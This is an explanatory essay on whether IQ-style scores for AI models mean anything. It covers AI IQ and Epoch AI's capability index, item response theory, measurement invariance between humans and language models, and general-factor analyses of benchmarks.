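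AI IQ and Tracking AI give different scores to top models. VentureBeat lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on Tracking AI. About 1 in 52 people would score 131 or higher, and about 1 in 320 would score 141 or higher. Because AI IQ has no human sample behind it, there is no way to tell which score is closer to the model's "real" IQ.

Shea also publishes an "EQ", for emotional intelligence, that depends on similar judgement calls. Half of it comes from a benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude grades the answers. Because Claude may favour Anthropic's models, he subtracts 200 points from their scores on that benchmark before converting them.

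Within weeks of the launch, Shea had expanded the index from 12 benchmarks in four dimensions to 18 in five. If the dimensions still have equal weight, each now makes up a fifth of the IQ instead of a quarter, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. Some change was unavoidable, because benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models as scores rise. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so any curve gives all three the same implied IQ on that benchmark. Every replacement benchmark needs a new hand-drawn curve.

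### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using a statistical method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Suppose Ana gets 60% on a hard exam and Ben gets 80% on an easy one. Nobody can rank them from those two results. But if Carla took both exams and got 50% on the hard one and 90% on the easy one, then Ana did better than Carla and Ben did worse, so Ana is probably ahead of Ben. With enough overlap, a computer can estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time.

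AI models are in the same position as these students, because developers tested the models of 2023 on benchmarks that are now too easy to be worth running. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, treats each model as a student and each benchmark as one long question with partial credit. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven benchmarks per model.

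The index uses this formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- **score** is the share of the benchmark that the model should get right, from 0 to 1.
- **C** is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- **a** is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
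- **e** is the mathematical constant 2.718...

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, because the exponent is then zero and the formula gives 1/2. As C increases, the expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

For example, a model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of the benchmark ARC-AGI, which is 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72%. The same model should get 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, while WeirdML can compare models over a much wider range.

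Epoch AI starts from the scores and searches for the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce all of them. It leaves out release dates and training compute, so any upward trend in the index comes from the benchmark results alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end of the scale gives little information about how far above or below the benchmark the model is.

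Standard item response theory uses individual right and wrong answers, which aren't available for many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks instead, and they acknowledge that splitting one into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without testing anything new.

### Why the numbers look like IQs

The predicted scores depend only on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability (C) and difficulty (D). They stay the same if 10 is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every slope is halved. The data therefore don't determine where zero is or how large one point is, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both.

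Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to get a convenient range. If it had set them to 0 and 1, Claude Fable 5, now at 162, would score 1.62.

Epoch AI compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test only because both are meant to capture a broad ability instead of a specific skill. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162, but that doesn't make it comparable to a person with an IQ of 162, a score that fewer than 1 person in 50,000 has. The average IQ is 100, but an ECI of exactly 100 doesn't make MPT-30B, a language model from 2023, comparable to an average adult.

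Here are the scores of several models on three scales, with the ECI figures from Epoch AI's table of models:

| Model | AI IQ | Tracking AI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | – | 126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 131 | 141 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 | 145 (Pro version) | 156 (Pro version: 159) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 132 | – | 156 |
| GPT-5.5 | 136 | – | 159 |

AI IQ and the ECI rank these models in almost the same order, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.5 are 61 points apart on one scale and 33 on the other. A "ten-point gain" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which index it refers to.

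ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because it estimates all the models' scores together. Two of its tables give Claude Opus 4.6 slightly different scores, 155.0 and 155.6. The 90% interval is 153 to 157 in one table and 152 to 163 in the other. A difference of a point or two between models is usually too small to interpret.

### Adding people to the index

Neither anchor of the ECI is human. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes an attempt to add people. Its researchers collected human results from the benchmark literature, entered each group of people into the database as though it were an AI model, and let the formula place it. They used a raw scale like the one in the 2025 paper, on which GPT-5 scored 2.81 in their version:

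| Group | Results behind it | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH level 5 40%, GSM8K 96.8%, OSWorld 72.4% | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | 2.97 |
| Top performer | MATH level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% | 4.53 |

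Average humans here are mostly paid online crowd workers. Skilled generalists, who are educated people working outside their own field, scored just below Claude 3 Opus. Domain experts, who have PhD-level training in the subject, scored level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab estimated from the trend in the best models that AI passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. It forecast that AI would pass top performers in October 2027.

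The evidence for these positions is very thin. On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the skilled generalists' 40% comes from one computer science student, and the top performers' 90% comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators, and the finance figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the skilled generalists scored slightly below chance, so their score can't be used to measure how far their ability fell below what the questions require.

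The average human's position is based on two results, or three if the researchers used TriviaQA. This general-knowledge benchmark appears in both their list of human results and their list of removed benchmarks. They removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that people find easy and AI models used to find hard. With those benchmarks included, average humans came out as more capable than domain experts.

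This happened because the studies had tested different people on different things. Crowd workers had taken the common-sense tests, which count as difficult in the index because early models failed them. Experts had mostly taken hard science exams, so they got no credit for common sense. When the researchers filled in perfect scores for skilled generalists and experts on tests that average people nearly always pass, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Better data might well fix the ordering, but for now the sensible-looking order in the table depends on which benchmarks the researchers kept.

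The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges most of this, and warns that a model at "domain expert level" can't necessarily replace an expert at work. Its forecast still looks too precise. The 95% interval runs only from May 2027 to March 2028 because it leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. Their placement depends on two results, one of them from GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

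### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. It also says that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. For example, when the index launched, every five additional ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizons.

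In his August 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Lewis rejects the claim of linearity. He accepts that the index can rank models, but his general objection to measures of AI applies here too, because the formula rather than the data determines the size of the gaps between models.

By the formula, raising an ARC-AGI score from 50% to 51% takes 0.19 ECI points, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 3.3, more than 17 times as much. The difference comes from the decision to relate ability to scores with a logistic curve, not from a measurement of the extra ability required. Statisticians call this curve the link function.

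Other curves fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues tried a "clipped" line, which stays at 0%, rises in a straight line to 100%, then stays flat. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. On the clipped line, every percentage point between 0% and 100% corresponds to the same increase in capability, so the 17-fold difference disappears.

Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Lewis notes that chess ratings were once based on the assumption that players' performances followed a bell curve, but switched to a logistic curve because weaker players were winning more often than the bell curve predicted. Telling the two curves apart requires good data on very lopsided games. For AI, it would require reliable scores close to 0% and 100%, where benchmark results are noisiest.

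Lewis doesn't think the choice between common link functions matters much for the overall picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals, and the charts look similar. But this doesn't show that the gaps between scores are right. A ranking goes up by one with every new leading model, however small the improvement, so a company could make progress look faster by splitting one big upgrade into a hundred small releases.

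He puts more weight on the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. On a logistic curve, the step from 20% to 50% always takes as much capability as the step from 50% to 80%. There is no obvious reason why this should hold for science questions, coding tasks and geography puzzles alike. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the same results fit many different spacings of the models and fix only their order.

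The assumption matters because people design new benchmarks to separate current models, since a benchmark that all models pass or all models fail can't distinguish between them. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark was better than the last at detecting small differences, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The slope parameter is supposed to correct for this, but it can only do so if the curves share one shape.

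Lewis found signs that the benchmarks have changed in this way. Those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates together. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and are especially good at such tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from a shift in what the index measures. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes would also be steeper if the index were working properly.

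Adding more benchmarks may not help. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks are so similar that 20 of them showing the same trend might be worth only about three independent observations. The post also gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or learning one skill that 60 similar problems required.

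A scale with equal intervals would still only measure how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly. If one person gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first person's odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times the second's, but few people would call the first 2.25 times better at mathematics.

In an early version of the index that included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people found this hard to believe, since many users had been less impressed by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals don't measure how much more impressive one model is than another.

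Lewis is right about the intervals, and calling every ten-point gain equally impressive is a convention. Epoch AI's claim of linearity is true in a narrow mathematical sense, because ten ECI points multiply a model's odds on ARC-AGI by about eight wherever it starts on the scale. But a rise from 100 to 110 takes the expected score from 0.007% to 0.06%, which nobody would notice, while a rise from 140 to 150 takes it from about 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same ten points only about double the odds.

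This weakens the claim that progress has sped up, but doesn't refute it. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. The reasoning models score from 137 to 162 and the others from 126 to 138, so the two ranges barely overlap. If both groups were really improving at the same rate, a point in the higher range would have to represent less than half as much ability as a point in the lower one. The data can't rule that out, but it would be a large distortion.

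The statistical test for a change of pace is also weak. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier had increased by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024. When they ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. Refitting the index with other curves, or using only benchmarks older than the models they score, would show how much of the speed-up depends on Epoch AI's choices.

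The rankings are more reliable. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the frontier typically rose by between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units a year. Models also scored slightly higher on benchmarks that the big developers advertise than on others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The ECI can therefore show with some confidence that Claude Fable 5, at 162, is far ahead of the original GPT-4, at 126. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within a point and a half of Claude Fable 5 and have intervals about six points wide, so the ECI can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better than any of them.

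## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and in machines

Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an IQ score for a machine implies that the machine has about as much of some ability as people with the same score. This comparison is valid only if the test works the same way for machines as for people, which researchers can partly check.

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait its makers say it measures. In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a strict definition, under which the trait has to exist and differences in the trait have to cause differences in the scores. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they rely on indirect evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists five kinds: the content of the questions, how test-takers arrive at their answers,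 how answers to different questions correlate, how the scores relate to outside measures, and what happens when people act on the scores.

Measurement invariance, a narrower condition, requires a test to relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. An English vocabulary test may measure verbal ability well among native speakers, but among people who started learning English last year it mostly measures how much English they know. A new learner and a native speaker with the same low score probably differ in verbal ability.

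### What has to be equal

The usual statistical model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The trait is how much of the ability the test-taker has, in standard deviations from the average. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The intercept is the result expected from someone of average ability, so an easy question has a high intercept. The noise covers everything else, such as lucky guesses. Right-or-wrong answers need a curve instead of a straight line, but the logic is the same. Researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts by factor analysis, in which they give many people the same questions and work out which answers rise and fall together.

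Two groups can match at several levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What matches | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which traits | The general structure of the two groups' abilities |
| Metric | The loadings too | A gap between two machines with a gap between two people |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | A machine's score with a person's score |

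Lin points out that the first two levels are necessary but not sufficient for comparing people's scores with those of language models. The full definition, from the statistician William Meredith, is stricter still and requires that two test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

Here is an invented example. Three test-takers each solve 21 of 30 puzzles, and a newspaper converts all three scores to an IQ of 130 using the human norms. Leaving out the noise, these are the equations behind their scores:

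| Test-taker | Expected score | Trait behind a score of 21 | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 15 + 3 × trait | 2 | 130 |
| A machine with a lot of practice on the format | 18 + 3 × trait | 1 | 115 |
| A machine that mostly recalls answers | 21 + 0.5 × trait | 0 | 100 |

The machine with practice has a higher intercept, so it gets three more answers right than a person of the same ability. Its loading is the same as the person's, so one more right answer represents the same difference in ability, a third of a standard deviation. For the machine that mostly recalls answers, one more right answer represents two standard deviations. If its next version scored 22, a large improvement in ability would appear as only a small rise in score.

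The way an ability produces a test score can also differ between people and machines. A language model can pass the Digit Span test by copying the digits from its prompt, so an equation that predicts people's scores from their working memory doesn't describe how the model gets its score, whatever value is entered for working memory.

### The argument against human tests for machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI.

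Psychologists write a test's questions for a particular population, try them out on a sample, and keep the ones that fit their statistical model. The model's loadings and intercepts describe that population and may be wrong for any other. This is why nobody would use the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to assess young children.

Anyone who compares two populations therefore has to show measurement invariance first. If the test works differently in the two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between them, and in both cases equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait.

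Sühr and colleagues observe that people treat AI scores on IQ tests, exams and personality questionnaires as evidence of human traits without this check. They conclude that this is unjustified and call it an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring.

If nobody has shown that a test works the same way in machines as in people, we can conclude only that we don't know whether it does. Calling it a mistake to give human tests to machines requires evidence that the tests behave differently in machines. Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where any reading is meaningless because the robot has no pulse. Language models differ from the robot arm because it is still an open question whether they have something like human reasoning ability.

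### Personality questionnaires

There is strong evidence that personality tests don't measure the same thing in people and in language models. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a study by Sühr, Dorner and two colleagues, language models often agreed with both statements.

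A model that agrees equally with opposite items gets an average score. If it answers 4 on a five-point scale for both "extraverted" and "introverted", the second answer is reverse-scored as 2, and the mean is 3. In one large human sample, the average scores for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model can therefore get a human-looking profile without having a personality.

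*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers 56 models and a range of personality and risk-taking tests. A tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% in people. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg compared the factor structure of two questionnaires in people and in three models, and concluded that the traits these questionnaires measure in people may not exist in the models at all.

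The worked example in the ICML paper is less convincing. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and examined its answers to one statement about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, this statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers (0.60 squared). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance.

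But the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure comes from random variation in one model's answers. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, their open-mindedness would hardly change between sittings, so the loading might well be low too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

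### Ability questions

These failures don't necessarily apply to ability tests. A model that agrees with everything scores in the middle of a personality scale, but a model that always picks the first option on an IQ test scores about as badly as one that guesses. A high score requires right answers, even if some of them come from memory. But a model with a high score may not be able to solve the other problems that people with that score can solve.

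The blogger Cremieux made an early attempt to test whether IQ puzzles measure the same thing in people and in machines in 2024, soon after Lott published his first AI rankings. Cremieux described 26 matrix puzzles in words, as Lott had, and gave them to Claude 3 Opus 50 times. The human results came from a published study of the same puzzles.

A single factor, roughly general skill at these puzzles, accounted for the human results very well. When Cremieux grouped the puzzles into eight sets, their loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. Claude's answers were almost identical every time, so there was too little variation to estimate its loadings. The human and Claude results therefore couldn't be compared in this way, and they don't show that Claude's abilities have a different structure.

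Cremieux could still compare which puzzles people and Claude got right. Groups of people with different amounts of training tended to succeed on the same puzzles, but Claude's successes were unrelated to theirs. To see whether the verbal format was responsible, Cremieux gave the verbal questions to 36 people on Discord. Their results matched the other people's but had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. With only 26 puzzles, that correlation could easily be off by 0.3 or 0.4, but it rules out a close match.

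Claude 3 Opus is much older than the best current models, which solve nearly every puzzle on tests like Mensa Norway's. When a model gets every puzzle right, nobody can tell which ones are harder for it, so this kind of check doesn't work for models with top scores.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues ran a larger comparison on exam questions in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They also ran each of six chatbots 20 times on each test. Three of the chatbots were older, such as GPT-4o, and three were newer, such as GPT-5.2.

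On the chemistry test, the students and chatbots had similar totals but did well on different questions:

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of mass in a reaction (17) | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration through a series of steps (16) | 43% | 92% |
| Reading a diagram of particles in a solution (6) | 92% | 48% |
| Volumes of gases in a reaction (15) | 78% | 37% |
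| Average over all 22 questions | 71% | 76% |

Across the 22 questions, the published success rates of students and chatbots have a correlation of about −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard would not have helped predict which ones the chatbots would get wrong.

Zeinfeld and colleagues used differential item functioning analysis, a method that test publishers use to find questions that are unfair to some group. They compared students and chatbots that did equally well on the rest of the test. If one group still does better on a question, that question depends on something besides the shared ability. Their preferred version of the analysis flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions.

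As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers 50 times. On the entrance exam, the method flagged no questions in any of those runs, so its results for the chatbots are unlikely to be due to chance. It was a little less reliable on the chemistry test, where one of the ten questions flagged for the chatbots was also flagged in more than a tenth of the random runs.

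Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry questions. The chatbots had an advantage where a formal rule gives the answer and intuition misleads students. They had a disadvantage on diagrams and on questions that leave necessary information unstated. In question 15, for instance, students had to realise that gas volumes measured under the same conditions are proportional to the amounts of gas.

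This is direct evidence against invariance on two ability tests. However, the method estimates ability from the other questions on the same test, so it can detect questions that are unusual compared with the rest but not an advantage that applies to all of them. A model that had memorised every answer would appear to have very high ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues also pooled the older and newer chatbots, whose scores formed two separate clusters, so some of the trouble with diagrams may have been limited to the older ones.

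If the same questions were hard for models and students, exam publishers could try out new questions on models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025) compared 18 models with people on questions in reading, US history and economics. The match was best for reading, but not very strong overall. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which a language model's difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.9 points, on questions whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. Models can still partly distinguish easier questions from harder ones, so the agreement in these studies was above zero, whereas it was roughly zero on the matrix puzzles and the chemistry test.

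A model that appears to match people on a test can also fail when the wording changes slightly. Lin recounts a claim that GPT-4 understood stories about characters with false beliefs as well as a six-year-old. On a trickier version of such stories, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. Most people would expect a child who understood the first story to understand the second.

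These ability studies mostly agree, but they cover few tests and mainly older models. None estimated loadings for an IQ test across many different models. To do that, researchers would have to decide which models make up the population. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from the same few originals.

### What a score predicts

IQ scores matter mostly because they predict other outcomes, a property psychologists call predictive validity. In people, they correlate at roughly 0.5 with school grades and less strongly with performance at work.

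Even in people, a test score can lose its predictive value when it starts to reflect something other than intelligence. Cremieux describes a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad in which students took a medical school admission exam and later retook it. The first scores were related to intelligence and predicted the students' grades over three years. The second scores were related much more to memory and didn't predict grades. If practice can change what people's scores measure by the second attempt, there is little reason to assume that a heavily trained machine's score predicts the same things as a person's score.

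An AI model's results on some benchmarks predict its results on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) estimated models' capabilities from one set of benchmarks and used them to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the estimate. It also found that the dominant factor in such data is often just a proxy for model size.

That makes the predictions less impressive. Children's height predicts their vocabulary, because older children have more of both, but it doesn't help you guess which of two eight-year-olds knows more words. Similarly, a puzzle score might predict a law exam score across models of very different sizes but be nearly useless for predicting which of two similar-sized models would do better. Kearns's method separates size from capability, and it predicted more accurately than the earlier methods that didn't.

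Predicting professional work from an exam is harder. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, which law graduates take to become lawyers. In VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that bar exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills that are hard to test by computer. A learning scientist similarly argues in Communications of the ACM that exams in general were only ever the best available proxies for a person's wider skills.

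A test that works for people can miss an error that only machines commonly make. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US federal judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Law examiners never needed to test whether candidates invent cases, because people who know enough law to pass very rarely do. One incident doesn't show how often AI systems invent cases or how this relates to their exam scores.

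Predictions from tests of attitudes have failed more clearly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not track their behaviour on related tasks. Sühr and colleagues recommend writing new tests for machines, but this may not be enough to fix the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between models' answers and their behaviour even for a questionnaire designed for language models.

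The most encouraging evidence about ability comes from outside IQ testing. Epoch AI's index has risen together with METR's time horizon, which is based on tasks much closer to paid work than matrix puzzles are. Trusting a machine's IQ score as much would require similar evidence, such as models scoring 130 reliably writing better software than models scoring 115.

### If invariance fails

Defenders of using human tests on AI can reply that invariance often fails between groups of people too. Sühr and colleagues agree that it does, for instance when a word has different meanings in different cultures. When this happens, psychologists correct or remove the faulty questions, or avoid comparing those groups, rather than give up on testing.

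Flagged questions can also be removed when comparing people with machines, but this can change the result a lot. On the 12 questions that remain after removing the ten flagged ones from the chemistry test, the students average 73% and the chatbots 85%, so the chatbots' lead grows from 5 percentage points to 12. Whether this comparison is fairer depends on whether the test is supposed to measure diagram reading as part of chemistry ability, which statistics can't determine.

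Another reply is that it doesn't matter what a score measures as long as it predicts something useful. If models with higher matrix scores wrote better software, a company could use the scores to choose a model without taking a view on machine intelligence. This works well for comparing models, but the evidence that the scores predict performance has to come from models. How people with an IQ of 130 perform isn't evidence of how a machine with that score will perform, so calling the score an IQ adds nothing to the prediction.

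Another option is to drop the comparison with people and use benchmarks only to rank models, which Sühr and colleagues largely accept. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed the same. Such rankings are only stable among models with the same training data, though, and competing AI companies train on different data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that leaderboard totals contain substantial noise, so a higher rank doesn't always reflect a real difference in capability.

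Even ranking models requires a test that works the same way for all of them. MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam-style questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a gain of 10 percentage points in law counts as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A developer could move a model up the ranking by training it on legal questions, but this would not raise its general intelligence.

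## One general score or a profile of abilities

A combined score for law, chemistry and puzzles can measure general intelligence only if the separate scores have something in common, as they do in people. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models, but this alone does not show that one scale of general ability could cover both people and models.

### Finding a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation between pairs of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

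To find the general factor, researchers give many people the same tests, correlate every pair of tests, and look for the one weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the best total captures this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it accounts for 10%, the same as a single test. Factor analysis excludes noise and variance specific to each test, so it gives somewhat lower figures. In people, the general factor (g) usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

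This calculation uses only differences between members of a group, so a group of identical people would have no general factor, however clever they were. Abilities that nearly every adult has, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, therefore contribute little to g, although they are a large part of human intelligence.

A general factor also doesn't have to be a single thing in the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Some psychologists have proposed such a cause, for example processing speed. Others think different tests draw on many overlapping processes, which would produce a general factor even if there were no general ability.

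### The same analysis on language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so they kept only 591. (Looser filters, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.) They chose 12 tests to represent four areas of human ability: reasoning, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge.

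All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Models therefore have a stronger general factor than people, at least on these tests. The correlations were high partly because the tests were long, which reduces noise. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full IQ test. None involved spatial ability, and nine of the 12 used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU.

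Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54 between the score and the number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill a model picked up in training. A test of intelligence should use unfamiliar problems, and it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Finding a general factor doesn't settle this, because achievement produces one too. For example, in a school with pupils of all ages, those with more years of teaching do better in every subject.

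A follow-up, *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), made it more practical to give people and models the same test. It cut three benchmarks, one of which has 10,042 questions, to about 60 questions each, and scores on the short versions correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full ones. A person could finish 60 questions in one sitting, but the analysis used only results from models, so the short tests would still need to be tried on people.

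Later studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. But later models are better at nearly everything, which raises all the correlations between benchmarks. When he removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. Most of the general factor therefore remains, but some of it reflects only the progress of AI over those years.

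Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. In three successive generations of models, it accounted for 92%, 80% and then 64% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. The last figure comes from only four models, though, and four models with unrelated scores would give around 60% on average. He acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

His evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general factor is weaker than it looks. Once he removes the factor, the five benchmarks correlate negatively with one another, at −0.24 on average, but most of this correlation results from the method itself. The benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. Five such sets of scores would have an average correlation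 of about −0.25 in almost any data.

### Why two general factors don't make one scale

Suppose three people and three models take a vocabulary test and a set of picture puzzles. The scores are invented:

| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Picture puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Eli | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fay | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Old model | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle model | 80 | 20 | 50 |
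| New model | 90 | 30 | 60 |

Among the people, every extra point in vocabulary comes with an extra point on the puzzles, and the same is true among the models. Each group has a perfect general factor because a single number captures all the differences within it.

Eli and the middle model both average 50, but Eli solves 50% of the puzzles and the model solves 20%. Someone who knew only the model's vocabulary score and reasoned about the model as they would about a person would expect it to solve 80%.

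Putting all six in one analysis makes things worse. The correlation between the two tests is now −0.54, and the dimension that captures most of the variance is the vocabulary score minus the puzzle score. This dimension separates models from people but doesn't measure who is more able.

The comparison also depends on how much each test counts. If vocabulary counts double, the middle model scores 60 and beats Eli's 50, but if the puzzles count double, it scores 40 and loses. Changing these weights doesn't affect the order within either group, so a total can work well for ranking people and for ranking models but not for comparing a person with a model. In measurement invariance terms, the two groups here have equal loadings but different intercepts.

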